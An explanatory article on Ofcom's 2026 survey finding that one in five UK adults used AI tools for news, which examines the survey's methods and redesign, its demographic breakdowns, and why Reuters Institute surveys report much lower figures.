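# Ofcom's 2026 finding that one in five Britons use AI for news

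## What is Ofcom's news survey, and how is it carried out?

On 15 September 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported that 21% of UK adults had used an AI tool such as ChatGPT to get news in the past month. Ofcom had not asked about AI in its news survey before, as Ponsford noted in the trade publication Press Gazette (*One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026).

An AI tool is any app or service that answers with text generated by a language model, a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. The 21% comes from the News Consumption Survey, Ofcom's yearly study of how people in the UK get their news and what they think of it. The results appeared in Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026). The press headline, *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026), was a little stronger than the survey question, because "keeping up" suggests a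 habit and the question covers the past month. Someone who got news from a chatbot once in that time counts the same as someone who does so every morning.

### Why a regulator measures news

Ofcom, short for the Office of Communications, is a public body that answers to Parliament. Its responsibilities cover television, radio, video on demand, telecoms, the radio spectrum and the post, and the Online Safety Act added the safety of online services. Several of Ofcom's duties are hard to carry out without a survey about the news.

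The oldest concern is public service broadcasting, meaning the BBC, ITV, Channel 4 and the other channels with a public duty to provide certain kinds of programme, including news. Ofcom has run the adult survey every year since 2013. In 2017, when a new royal charter made it responsible for regulating the BBC, Ofcom rebuilt the survey and added children aged 12 to 15. When the 2024 survey showed online news drawing level with television, Ofcom began a review of public service media. According to City AM's *Ofcom launches review as online news overtakes TV for first time*, Ofcom would first assess how well the broadcasters had served audiences online, and then consider changes to regulation or the law.

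Ofcom also monitors media plurality, that is, whether people can get news from a range of independent organisations without any one of them having too much influence over public opinion. Counting newspapers and channels used to capture much of this. It captures less now that so many people get news through Facebook or Google, which employ no reporters but decide which stories appear first. For an earlier study of plurality, Ofcom defined such companies as services that stand between publisher and reader and "have an influence over the news seen". Ofcom research published in 2024, listed under *Attitudes to news*, found that influence to be significant. An AI tool that selects and rewords news has at least as much room to shape what people learn, so it makes sense for a plurality regulator to start counting its users.

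Finally, Ofcom has a duty to promote and research media literacy, roughly people's ability to use media and judge what they find there. It uses a separate survey for this, which also provides the best official figure for how many Britons use AI for any purpose.

### Who answers the questions

Critical Research, a market research firm, surveyed 5,397 people aged 16 and over for the 2026 results, according to Ofcom's *Annex Methodologies* (2026). Of these, 3,718 (69%) filled in the survey online. Interviewers questioned the other 1,679 (31%) in person and typed the answers into a computer. Ofcom now aims for a 70:30 split between online and in-person responses, instead of the earlier 60:40.

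In-person interviews are expensive, but they reach people who do not use the internet, whom an online panel would miss. Those people do not use ChatGPT either, so a survey that left them out would overstate the share of all adults who get news from AI. For the same reason, the move from 60:40 to 70:30 could slightly raise the figures for online services unless the weighting corrects for it.

Weighting means counting a group's answers for more when the sample has too few of its members, and for less when it has too many. Ofcom describes the sample as nationally representative, but the annex refers readers to a technical report for the weights. Two related surveys give an idea of the usual practice. For its Public Service Media Tracker, which has the same contractor and the same 70:30 mix, Ofcom set quotas for region, age and gender, household socio-economic group, working status and hours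 spent online, and then weighted the results to the 2021 census. The quota for hours online is sensible because people who sign up for online surveys probably spend more time online than most. For the 2022 edition of the news survey, Ofcom's *Adults News Consumption Survey combined F2F and online technical report* describes matching the online respondents to official statistics on recent internet users, by traits that included region, working status and ethnicity.

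The survey's sample is large enough that sampling error is a minor concern. If the 5,397 people were a pure random sample, a result of 21% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. Quotas and weights make the true margin somewhat wider, but not wide enough for the real figure to be one in ten. The wording of a question can affect the result far more than sampling error does.

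Children aged 12 to 15 take a survey of their own, entirely online, and they are not part of the 21%.

Outsiders can check much of this. The survey is an official statistic, and Ofcom's *Statistical release calendar 2026* (2025) shows that the data tables, questionnaire and individual responses came out on 14 May 2026, four months before the report that made headlines.

### What Ofcom changed

The 2026 results are the first from a redesigned survey. Ofcom changed what it asks respondents to count as news, the period it asks them about, and when it interviews them.

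The most important change is the broader idea of news. The questionnaire for Ofcom's old *News Consumption Survey* began by telling people that the study was about "how people get their news". Its central question, which Ofcom's *News consumption in the UK 2024 supporting data* (2024) reproduces, was "which of the following do you use for news nowadays?" Someone who opened Facebook to look at a cousin's photographs and scrolled past a headline about interest rates would reasonably not tick Facebook, because they weren't using it for news. The new survey encourages people to include such moments, which researchers call incidental exposure: coming across news while doing something else. This can also happen with AI tools. A person might ask a chatbot to plan a weekend in Paris and learn from the answer that the trains are on strike.

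Ofcom had seen a broad prompt raise its figures years earlier. In 2012 its interviewers began by asking people what they considered to be news, what interested them and what they thought society ought to know about. Respondents therefore had sport and celebrity gossip in mind as well as politics when they were asked about their habits. In 2013 the interviewers asked about habits straight away, and the figures for platforms and sources fell. Ofcom's slides for that year, *News consumption in the UK* (2013), attribute the fall to the missing prompt. The interviews had also moved to an omnibus survey, where questions for several clients share one interview, so the prompt may not explain the whole fall. Still, the fall is consistent with the 2026 results, which followed a widening of the prompt.

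Next, Ofcom replaced "nowadays" with "the past month". People could honestly take "nowadays" to mean anything from daily to ever. The Media Leader's opinion piece *Dear Ofcom* had objected to the word and pointed to a wide gap between the news use that young people recall (16%) and the use that tracking software records (72%). The two methods may not measure quite the same thing, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless people forget, or don't count, much of what they read. A fixed month gives people a definite period to recall, but it also sets a low bar, because one occasion is enough to count.

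The third change is that Ofcom now interviews continuously, with a target for each month, instead of in two short waves. For the 2024 results, the waves ran from 6 November to 3 December 2023 and from 26 February to 23 March 2024, according to Ofcom's *News consumption in the UK 2024 report* (2024). A big story during one wave could affect the whole year's findings, while one in January would not show up. Ofcom says continuous interviewing captures ups and downs across the year. It plans to interview all year from now on, but the 2026 results use only interviews from the start of November 2025 to the end of March 2026. That is almost the same period as before with the gap filled in, so April to October is still not covered.

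### How much the redesign moved the numbers

Ofcom says the new approach raised reported news use on every platform. Ofcom's *Top trends from our latest look at the UK's news habits* (2025) contains the last figures from the old design, and comparing them with the 2026 figures gives a rough idea of the size of the increase.

| Share of UK adults who get news | 2025, old design | 2026, new design |
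|---|---|---|
| In any form | 96% | 96% |
| Online | 70% | 82% |
| Through any online intermediary | about 60% | 73% |
| From the BBC | 67% | 77% |
| From ITV | 34% | 50% |
| On Facebook | 30% | 39% |
| Average minutes of news a day | 61 | 72 |

The ITV row is the clearest evidence that the change in questions raised the figures. Ofcom had recorded a decline in ITV's news audience since 2019, and it is not believable that the audience then grew by nearly half within a year, so most of the increase must come from the questions. The unchanged top row fits this explanation. Nearly everyone follows some news however the question is worded, but a broader prompt and a fixed month help people remember more of the places where they came across it.

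Ofcom's documents differ on whether the new data can be compared with earlier years. The release calendar says the data "should not be compared to previous years", and the annex calls direct comparison impossible. The *News Report* advises only caution, and itself reports that the gap between Facebook and YouTube as places for news has halved since 2025. That may well be right. The gap would still be meaningful if the new questions raised the figures for both services by a similar amount, but there is no guarantee that they did. Ofcom's *News in a changing media landscape* (2026), the survey's home page, carries a similar warning about an earlier break in the series, after changes made in 2018.

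There is no earlier figure for AI, so nobody can mistake the change of method for a trend. But nobody knows what figure the old questions would have produced. It would probably have been less than 21%, if the change affected the AI figure as it did the others in the survey.

The precise wording of the AI question matters for the same reason. Ponsford paraphrases it as whether people had used AI to access news over the past month. The overview of Ofcom's report gives the result but not the question, which is part of the 14 May questionnaire. Readers can check there whether respondents were supposed to count the AI-written answers that now appear above ordinary search results.

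### Platforms, intermediaries and sources

Ofcom uses three everyday terms in a narrow sense. A platform is a whole method of distribution (television, radio, print or online). A source is an organisation that creates news stories, such as the BBC or a newspaper. "News provider" means much the same and is harder to misread. An online intermediary is a service that passes on other organisations' news without producing its own. When someone watches a BBC report on YouTube, the platform is online, the intermediary is YouTube and the source is the BBC. Ofcom would also call this viewing "off platform", because the BBC does not control YouTube.

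Ofcom classes AI tools such as ChatGPT as intermediaries, not sources of news, although newspapers and most people in conversation will call them sources. The 73% of adults who get news through an intermediary include people who use AI tools this way. Ofcom has not yet added AI tools to its glossary entry for online intermediaries, which lists search engines, news aggregators, social media and video-sharing platforms.

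The omission may be an oversight, but AI tools do fit the category badly. A news aggregator such as Apple News displays a publisher's article under the publisher's name. A chatbot writes a new text, perhaps from several articles, and the reader may not learn who did the reporting. It is debatable whether that still counts as passing on somebody else's news. This matters for a survey because people can say that they used ChatGPT far more reliably than they can say whose journalism they got from it.

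### What counts as an AI tool

People encounter AI tools in several ways, and the differences affect whether they remember using one. An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a service that people open on purpose and converse with. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, calls these chatbots "standalone" to distinguish them from AI inside other products. An AI search summary, such as Google's AI Overviews, is a short written answer that a search engine places above its list of links without the user asking for it. Assistants built into phones and smart speakers may also answer spoken questions about the headlines, with or without using a language model.

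Researchers differ on what counts as AI. The Reuters Institute's study is about standalone chatbots. *AI's got news for you*, a report on how AI handles news queries in the UK, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity (a search service built around AI answers) and Google AI Overviews, and described all four as AI tools. Survey respondents have no such definition to hand, so someone who typed a question into Google and read the summary at the top might report using a search engine, AI or both, and may well not have noticed a difference.

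### How many people use AI for anything

Ofcom reported in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) that 54% of UK adults use AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. The share was 79% among people aged 16 to 24 and 74% among those aged 25 to 34. These figures come from Ofcom's media literacy survey, which questioned 7,533 people aged 16 and over through online panels and in-person interviews between 29 September and 28 November 2025.

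The share has grown quickly, from 23% in 2023, according to Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes* report (2025), to 31% in 2024, according to the BBC's *Fewer UK adults posting on social media, Ofcom finds*. Ofcom also changed the method of this survey and describes the year's trends as indicative only, so some of the rise from 31% to 54% may be due to the new method, though probably not most of it. The Reuters Institute cites a separate study across six countries in which weekly use of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or images, grew slightly faster, from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

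Dividing one Ofcom figure by the other suggests that about two in five adults who use AI had got news from it in the past month. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from two surveys that asked different questions and whose dates only partly overlapped.

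## What did the 2026 survey find about AI and news?

The 21% covers all AI tools. Ponsford reports that 13% of adults had used ChatGPT, the most popular tool, for news in the past month. That 13% includes people who also used other AI tools, so the remaining 8% got news from AI without using ChatGPT. They make up nearly two in five of those who used AI for news, and they relied on tools such as Gemini, Copilot or perhaps the summary at the top of a Google search.

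Official estimates put the UK population aged 16 and over at roughly 56 million. On that basis, about 12 million people (21%) got news from an AI tool in a month, and about 7 million (13%) got it from ChatGPT. A sampling error of one percentage point would shift either estimate by more than half a million people, so it would be a mistake to quote them more precisely.

Ofcom defined news broadly, so it takes very little to be one of the 12 million. *Media Nations UK 2026*, Ofcom's yearly review of television, radio and online media, published some of the survey's first results in July 2026, along with the wording of a question. Ofcom reminded people to count every type of news, including politics, sport, entertainment, celebrities, local events and world events. If people applied that reminder to AI as well, the 21% includes both people who asked ChatGPT for last night's football scores and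 people who asked it to explain the Budget. Ofcom used the same definition for television and Facebook, so anyone who would exclude football scores from the AI figure would have to exclude them from those figures too.

### Who gets news from AI

AI use for news is highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 37%. Ofcom interviewed 981 people in this age group, which gives a margin of error of about three points, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the gap between this group and the average.

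The survey suggests that at least one in seven people aged 35 and over got news from an AI tool in the past month. People aged 16 to 34 gave 29% of the interviews, and the highest rate of use was 37%, among those aged 25 to 34. Even if those aged 16 to 24 had matched that rate, the under-35s would contribute 0.29 × 37, or about 11 of the overall 21 percentage points. The remaining 10 points must come from people aged 35 and over, who gave 71% of the interviews, so about 14% of them used AI for news. This calculation is rough because it uses the sample before weighting.

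Use of AI for news peaks at ages 25 to 34, which is a little surprising because the youngest adults are the keenest users of AI in general. Ofcom's media literacy survey found that 74% of people aged 25 to 34 use AI for any purpose, so the 37% figure for news suggests that about half of the AI users of that age had got news from it. Age differences in the use of other news sources, which Ofcom reports in *Media Nations*, may explain the peak.

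| Share who got news this way in the past month | All adults | 16–24 | 25–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55–64 | 65–74 | 75+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any online route | 82% | 92% | 92% | 90% | 86% | 83% | 76% | 47% |
| Television, including on demand | 79% | 69% | 75% | 75% | 79% | 81% | 87% | 90% |
| Radio, podcasts and other audio | 66% | 64% | 71% | 64% | 68% | 68% | 69% | 58% |
| Social media and video sharing | 60% | 78% | 77% | 71% | 62% | 55% | 41% | 22% |
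| Newspapers and magazines, print or online | 45% | 31% | 44% | 49% | 42% | 44% | 54% | 51% |

People aged 25 to 34, the age group most likely to use AI for news, see about 18 different news sources in a month, compared with about 12 for adults as a whole, according to Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults use AI tools to access news*. They are about as likely as those under 25 to get news online and on social media, but more likely to get it from television, from newspapers and magazines, and from audio, where they lead every other age group.

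People who follow more news may have more occasions to ask a chatbot about it. Another possibility is that some respondents tick more boxes than others on any list, and that such respondents are more common among people in their late twenties. Age-group averages can't settle this. Researchers would need to compare individuals to see whether the people who use AI for news are the same people who see 18 sources.

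Ofcom also found more AI use in the AB group. British market researchers grade households by occupation, usually that of the main earner. A and B are the top two grades, covering managers, administrators and professionals in senior or middle-ranking jobs, such as doctors, solicitors and head teachers. Income tends to follow occupation, but the grade doesn't measure it directly. Ofcom's figures don't explain why AI use is higher in this group, but it may be because many of these jobs involve reading and writing on a computer all day, often with an AI tool provided by the employer. Someone who already has Copilot open for work can easily ask it about the news.

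Use of most types of news source differs little between the UK's four nations. Online news reaches 82% of adults in England, 86% in Scotland and in Wales, and 83% in Northern Ireland. Social media and video sharing are most popular in Wales, at 69%, while Northern Ireland is the only nation where television (84%) is level with online. Ofcom interviewed 600 people in each of the three smaller nations, many more than their share of the population would require, so that it could report on them separately. But a figure of around 21% from 600 interviews has a margin of error of about three points, so an AI figure for Wales would have to be well above or below the UK average to suggest a real difference.

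### Children aged 12 to 15

Among the children in Ofcom's separate survey, 78% got news from social media and video-sharing platforms, most often TikTok (42%) and YouTube (38%). Fewer had watched television news (39%) or gone directly to a news organisation's website or app (16%).

Much of the news children see on YouTube and X still comes from established broadcasters. Of the children who use YouTube, 64% reported seeing news from UK broadcasters there, as did 70% of those who use X. But on TikTok, children who see news are slightly more likely to get it from influencers and independent commentators (46%) than from broadcasters (42%).

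Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November, found that chatbot use is more common among children than among adults, two thirds of whom use them. Those figures cover use for any purpose, including companionship, so they don't measure use for news. Children aged 12 to 15 told Ofcom that they were mostly interested in music, film, celebrities and sport, and much less interested in politics or international conflicts. Ofcom defines news broadly, though, so asking a chatbot about a transfer rumour would count as using it for news.

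### AI beside the other routes to news

AI is still a minor way of getting news compared with social media or television, but more people use it than use news aggregators such as Google News and Apple News.

| Route to news | Share of UK adults in the past month |
|---|---|
| Any online route | 82% |
| Television, including on demand | 79% |
| Any online intermediary | 73% |
| Social media and video sharing | 60% |
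| News providers' own websites and apps | 57% |
| AI tools | 21% |
| News aggregators | 17% |

These shares can't be added together because some rows include others and one person can use several routes. AI tools, aggregators and social media are all intermediaries, and every intermediary is an online route. Someone who watches the ten o'clock news, sees a BBC clip on Facebook and asks ChatGPT why mortgage rates have gone up appears in five of the seven rows.

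Many adults must use more than one kind of intermediary for news, because the shares using social media and video sharing, AI tools and aggregators add up to 98%, while only 73% of adults use any intermediary, including search engines. At least 48% must use both intermediaries and news providers' own sites or apps, because those two shares add up to 130%, but no more than 82% of adults get news online.

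Facebook brings news to 39% of adults and YouTube to 33%. Sky and Global, the radio company that owns LBC and Heart, each reach around a third. ChatGPT reaches 13%, which is well below all four but still a lot of people for one product that does no reporting.

### What AI users also see and hear

Only 5% of adults get news solely from intermediaries, without using television, radio, print or a news provider's own site. 2% get news only from social media.

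Ofcom gives these figures for intermediaries in general, but they also set limits for AI. Only 5% of adults depend entirely on intermediaries, while 21% use AI for news. About three quarters of AI news users, or at least 16% of adults, must therefore also get news from television, radio, print or a provider's own site. To estimate how many people get news only from AI, we can subtract the 2% who use only social media from the 5%. That leaves at most 3% of adults, but this group also includes people who rely only on search engines, only on aggregators or on a mixture of intermediaries, so the true figure is probably well under 3%.

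Ofcom concludes that intermediaries generally complement other ways of getting news rather than replace them. This is clearly right as a description of which sources people use in a month, but weaker as a claim about whether their habits are changing, because a survey of reach can't detect partial replacement. Someone who used to read six articles a day on the *Guardian* website and now reads one and asks a chatbot about the rest still counts as a user of both.

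The BBC is the news provider that AI users are most likely to come across outside AI tools, because it reaches so many people. In a month, 77% of adults get news from one of its own services, and BBC One alone reaches 59%. Including people who see BBC News only on social media or video-sharing platforms raises the total from 77% to 80% for all adults, and from 66% to 73% for those aged 16 to 24. Facebook and YouTube therefore bring the BBC some young people it would otherwise miss, though most of those who see its reports there already use the BBC directly.

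That extra reach comes only from social media and video sharing. If ChatGPT answers a question with facts that BBC reporters gathered, and the person asking never opens the BBC's page, the BBC's figure doesn't change.

The survey found that people use an average of 12 news sources a month. If the count follows Ofcom's definition of a source, it excludes ChatGPT. Adults who ask ChatGPT about the news typically also use the BBC in the same month, and perhaps ITV, a newspaper or two and whatever they come across on Facebook. A source counts even if someone only glances at it once, so the average doesn't mean that people carefully compare a dozen accounts of the same event.

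### How much time people spend

Reach shows how many people used AI for news at least once, but not how much of their news came from AI. Measuring that would require knowing how long they spent using it or how many stories they got from it.

Ofcom estimates that UK adults spend an average of 72 minutes a day on news. Of this, 34 minutes are online and 18 are on television, 久遠 (2026) reported in *英国成人の21%がAIでニュース接触 Ofcom調査、ChatGPT利用は13%* for the Japanese trade site Media Innovation. That leaves 20 minutes for radio, print and anything else. Of the online time, 26 minutes are through intermediaries and 8 are on news providers' own websites, according to Ponsford.

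Intermediaries reached more people with news than providers' own sites and apps did (73% against 57%), but the gap in average daily time was much wider, at 26 minutes against 8. If both averages cover all adults, including non-users, people who use intermediaries for news spend about 36 minutes a day on it (26 ÷ 0.73), while people who visit providers' sites and apps spend only about 14 minutes there (8 ÷ 0.57).

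AI's share of the time spent on news is unknown, because Ofcom's headline estimate of 26 minutes combines AI tools with search engines, aggregators, social media and video sharing. The 21% of people who use AI for news could be spending very different amounts of time on it. If each of them spent ten minutes a day getting news from AI, the average across all adults would be about two minutes a day, or 3% of all the time spent on news. If each asked a single question in the whole month and spent two minutes on the answer, the average would be less than one second a day.

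The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and probably nearer the low end, since ten minutes a day is more than the average adult spends on all news websites combined. Ofcom says it is exploring passive monitoring, in which software records what people open on their devices, so that researchers would not have to rely on people's memory alone. This would be especially useful for AI, because someone may spend half a minute on a news question in the middle of a conversation about something else, and few people would remember that weeks later.

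### Ofcom's own reading

Ian Macrae, Ofcom's director of market intelligence, sees AI as part of a larger change in how news reaches people. He thinks most people no longer look for news but receive it through online intermediaries, which increasingly run on AI, though they remain selective about which sources they trust. His comments appear in Chinese translation in 张's (2026) Xinhua report, *英调查：约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻*.

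More adults get news through intermediaries than from providers' own sites, and they spend three times as long getting it that way. But the survey can't show that most people don't seek out news, because its question deliberately combined news people look for with news they come across by chance. Nearly two thirds of the time spent on news is outside intermediaries, on television, radio, print and providers' own sites. Some of that news is also encountered by chance, such as a radio bulletin between songs, but people who sit down to watch the ten o'clock news have sought it out.

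Chatbots are an imperfect example of news that comes to people, because they mostly respond to questions, whereas a Facebook feed shows people headlines they didn't ask for. In that respect, asking ChatGPT what happened in Parliament today is more like buying a newspaper than scrolling through a feed. AI search summaries fit Macrae's description better, because they appear whether or not the person searching wanted one. The software that selects posts for a social media feed also fits, and it is AI in a broad sense, but Ofcom's 21% figure doesn't cover it.

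### The May 2026 elections

Ofcom ran another survey straight after the elections of 7 May 2026, when Scotland and Wales chose their parliaments and parts of England voted for councils and mayors. Ofcom asked 5,550 people who knew about the elections to say where they had seen news or information about them in the preceding weeks.

Leaflets and flyers were the most common source, reaching 61% of them, followed by the BBC's main television news programmes at 35% and online political advertisements at 25%. Social media came sixth among individual sources at 15%, just ahead of the BBC's online news at 14% and friends and family at 13%. Search engines reached 6%.

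No AI tool appears among the top 20, where the lowest entries are at 5%. This could be because few people got election news from AI or because Ofcom didn't offer it as an answer. The published list doesn't show whether AI was an option.

If AI was one of the answer options, a low figure would not be very surprising. In a month, 60% of adults get some kind of news from social media and video sharing, but only about a quarter as many people said they had got news about these elections from social media. If AI use fell in the same proportion, 21% would become about 5%, at the bottom of the list. This is only a rough guide, because the two surveys differ in whom they asked and how. The drop was much smaller for television, which gives 79% news of any kind in a month and had shown 62% news about the elections.

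## Why do other surveys find far fewer Britons using AI for news?

Ofcom's 21% is about five times the UK figure in the *Digital News Report 2026*, the Reuters Institute's yearly online survey of news habits in 48 markets. That survey found that 4% of people in the UK use AI chatbots for news each week, the lowest share in any market. The Reuters Institute's global figure rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, but *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) reports no change in the UK.

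Ofcom co-sponsors the Digital News Report, so it helps pay for both surveys. Their figures don't contradict each other, because the surveys asked different questions. Ofcom asked about a longer period, which explains part of the gap. The surveys also asked about different kinds of AI use, and that difference in wording probably explains most of the rest.

### The Reuters Institute's two surveys

According to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology*, the polling company YouGov ran the Digital News Report survey online from mid-January to the end of February 2026. YouGov set quotas for age, gender and region in every market, for education in nearly all of them, and for past vote in 13. It then weighted the answers to census or industry figures. The respondents come from online panels, not a random sample of the population, so the Institute doesn't publish a conventional margin of error. It generally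 ignores differences of two percentage points or less.

The Institute also runs a yearly survey about AI. For the latest edition, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026), YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of nine countries between 14 August and 28 September 2026. Six of the countries have been in the survey since 2024: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 9% of people across those six countries now use AI for news in a given week, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

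The 9% is an average across six countries, so Britain's own figure could be low. If the UK were still at 4%, the other five countries would need to average 10%, which is also the global figure in the Digital News Report. But the UK could equally have risen to 7% or 8% by September.

| | Ofcom's News Consumption Survey | Digital News Report 2026 | Generative AI and News Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
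| Interviews | 69% online, 31% in person | Online | Online |
| Dates | November 2025 to March 2026 | January and February 2026 | August and September 2026 |
| Period in the question | Past month | Past week | Past week |
| Kind of AI | AI apps or services | Standalone AI chatbots | Generative AI |
| Share using it for news | 21% in the UK | 4% in the UK, 10% across all markets | 9% across six countries |

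The Institute's two surveys give similar results, but they aren't fully independent evidence for the 4%. The same research centre wrote both questionnaires and the same company ran both surveys, so any quirk in the approach could affect both results.

### From a week to a month

More people will have used AI for news at least once in a month than in a week. The difference depends on how often the same people use it again.

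Measuring use over a month instead of a week isn't enough to raise a figure of 4% to 21%. If 4% of adults used a chatbot for news each week, and each week's users were entirely different people, the monthly figure would be about 17% (4% × 4.35 weeks). The actual monthly figure would be lower, because some people who ask ChatGPT about the news do so again in the following weeks.

A more realistic model divides each week's users into regulars, who use AI for news every week, and occasional users, who are different people each week.

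| Share of a week's users who are regulars | Monthly use if weekly use is 4% | Weekly use needed to reach 21% in a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 4.8% |
| Half | 11% | 7.9% |
| Three quarters | 7% | 11.4% |
| All | 4% | 21% |

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 34% of people had used a generative AI tool for any purpose in the past week, and 61% had ever used one. The share who had used one in the past month can't be higher than 61%, so it was at most 1.8 times the weekly share. If the same limit applied to news, 4% a week would become at most 7% a month.

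The limit for news is probably higher, though. Someone may use ChatGPT for work every day but ask it about the news only twice a month. But people who use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely. In the Digital News Report, 18% of "news lovers", the most interested and frequent followers of news, use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of people who get news just once a day. People who check the news several times a day have plenty of chances to ask again. A monthly figure between 7% and 11% seems a fair guess.

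The 4% in that guess isn't exact. With rounding alone, the survey result could be anything from 3.5% to 4.5%. The Digital News Report has usually questioned about 2,000 people per country, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points around 4%. The true share could therefore be 5%, or even 6% if we apply the Institute's two-point rule. At 5%, if each week's users were entirely different, the monthly figure would be 22%, so the longer period could just about explain the whole gap. But people do come back, and if half of each week's users returned every week, the monthly figure would be only 16%, even with a weekly share of 6%.

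Ofcom's figure for ChatGPT, 13% in the past month, is a better comparison with the Digital News Report than the 21% is, because ChatGPT is a standalone chatbot and the 21% may include other kinds of AI. A weekly rate of 4% would produce 13% in a month if about a third of each week's users returned every week, which is low but not absurd. Some people use only Gemini or Copilot, so the share using any chatbot must be higher than 13%. A gap therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the one between 4% and 21%.

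Both surveys also rely on memory, which can distort a monthly figure in either direction. People can easily forget a single question they asked a chatbot three weeks ago. They also tend to remember events as more recent than they were, which survey researchers call telescoping, so someone who used ChatGPT for news six weeks ago may report doing so in the past month. A question about the past week leaves less time for forgetting but is just as open to telescoping.

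The Reuters Institute warns that some of its results will not match data from web tracking. The gap can be large, as The Media Leader's comparison of young people's recalled and recorded news use showed. But tracking would help less with chatbots than with news websites. Any visit to the BBC News site is a visit to a news source, while a visit to ChatGPT could be about anything. Researchers would need to see the conversations to count news use, and many people would refuse to share them.

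### Age, interview method and dates

Several other differences between the surveys turn out to explain very little.

Differences in the age ranges surveyed explain little of the gap. Ofcom counts everyone aged 16 and over as an adult, while the Digital News Report starts at 18. The UK has roughly 1.6 million people aged 16 and 17, about 3% of Ofcom's adult population. Even if 40% of them used AI for news, a higher share than in any adult age group, excluding them would lower Ofcom's figure only from 21% to about 20.4%.

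The difference in interview method should, if anything, narrow the gap. The Institute points out that online surveys tend to overstate online habits because they miss people who are offline and under-represent older and poorer people. It advises readers to treat its results as describing the online population. In the UK the difference is small, since 95% of people are online according to the Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* (2026), and 4% of that group is 3.8% of the whole population. Ofcom's in-person interviews include people who are offline, which lowers its figure, but its figure is still higher than the Institute's.

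The in-person interviews can't plausibly explain why Ofcom's figure is so much higher, even if interviewers raised it somewhat by, for instance, explaining the question. Suppose 11% of Ofcom's online respondents used AI for news each month, which is near the top of the range implied by the Digital News Report. For the total to reach 21%, 43% of those interviewed in person would have had to say they used it (before weighting). That isn't believable for a group chosen partly to include people without the internet.

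The survey dates don't explain the gap either. YouGov's six weeks of interviews fell within Ofcom's five months, so both surveys cover the same winter. If Ofcom spread its interviews evenly, its average interview took place slightly earlier than YouGov's, and growth in AI use would have made Ofcom's figure lower than YouGov's.

### What people count as news

Ofcom reminded people to count news of every kind, including any they came across by chance. The Reuters Institute stresses that it asks specifically about use *for news*. For example, it asks which online news brands people have "used to access news online in the last week". Someone who asks a chatbot why energy bills are going up in April learns something about current affairs, but may not describe this as using the chatbot to access news. Ofcom's reminder makes that person more likely to answer yes.

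The Institute's AI survey indicates roughly how many people might be in this position. Across the six countries, 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week and 9% had used it for news, so at least 29% got information from AI without reporting that they got news. Simon and his colleagues also asked what kind of information people wanted, and found that 24% of respondents had researched a topic, 20% had asked for advice and 18% had asked factual questions.

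Much of this, such as asking how long to boil an egg or researching the Tudors, isn't news under any definition. But questions about a strike, an election, a football result or a tax change could count as either news or information, and the respondent has to choose. If a third of the people in the 29% had asked about something that Ofcom would count as news, the weekly figure for news would roughly double, from 9% to 19%. The third is only an illustration, but it shows that a broader definition of news could account for a ten-point difference without anyone giving a false answer.

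It isn't obvious which definition is better. A narrow one undercounts people who learn about public affairs from chatbots without thinking of it as news, while a broad one puts a question about a singer's divorce in the same category as one about the war in Iran. In late 2025, Reuters Institute researchers held ten long interviews in each of four countries, including the UK, to find out how people decide what counts as news.

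### Naming the apps

The surveys also present AI differently. 张 describes Ofcom's figure as covering news from AI "apps or services", and Ofcom reports a separate result for ChatGPT, so respondents must have been able to identify particular products. The Digital News Report lists AI chatbots as one option alongside other news sources, including television, newspapers and social media.

People generally remember more when a questionnaire gives them specific names. "ChatGPT" may remind someone of a question they asked it, while "AI chatbots", far down a list that starts with television, may not. People also tire of long lists and may stop once they have ticked the sources they use most. This would affect chatbots more than television, because chatbots are a minor source of news even for most of their users. Only 1% of respondents in the Digital News Report call AI their main source of news.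 A question devoted to AI risks overcounting, because it signals that the researchers are interested in AI, and some respondents will search their memories for a reason to say yes.

The size of this effect is currently a matter of judgement, but Ofcom could measure it by splitting its sample at random, showing one half a list of AI apps and giving the other half a single AI option among other news sources. With about 2,700 people in each half, a difference of more than two or three percentage points would be hard to put down to chance.

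### AI answers above the search results

The Digital News Report figure covers only standalone chatbots, so it excludes AI search summaries, the most common way people encounter AI-written text. Ofcom's figure may include some people who read these summaries. Google is a service and labels its summaries as AI, so a respondent could reasonably count them.

In the 2026 survey by Simon and colleagues, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated search answers in the past week. Exposure appears to be above average in the UK. PPC Land's *Public trust in AI generated news remains low despite rising usage* reports that in summer 2025, 64% of people in the UK had seen such answers in the past week, compared with an average of 54% across six countries. The figure was 70% in Argentina and 61% in the US. France was lowest at 29%, probably because Google had not introduced its AI Overviews there.

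The newest American figure is higher still, at 77%. It comes from *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, and counts US adults who see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. That is a looser test than "in the past week", so the difference between 61% and 77% doesn't measure growth.

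These figures all cover searches on any subject, and most people who saw a summary were probably looking for something like a recipe, a symptom or a shop's opening hours. In the UK, Google currently withholds AI Overviews from searches directly about the latest events and shows a row of publishers' stories instead, but it does provide them for background questions. A search for this morning's news from Iran should bring up articles, while one about the causes of the conflict may well bring up a summary.

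Even so, if only one in ten of the 64% had counted a search summary as getting news from AI, and none of those people had used a chatbot for news, they would account for about six points of Ofcom's 21%. That is close to the eight-point gap between the 21% and the share who used ChatGPT, although Gemini, Copilot and other chatbots must account for some of that gap.

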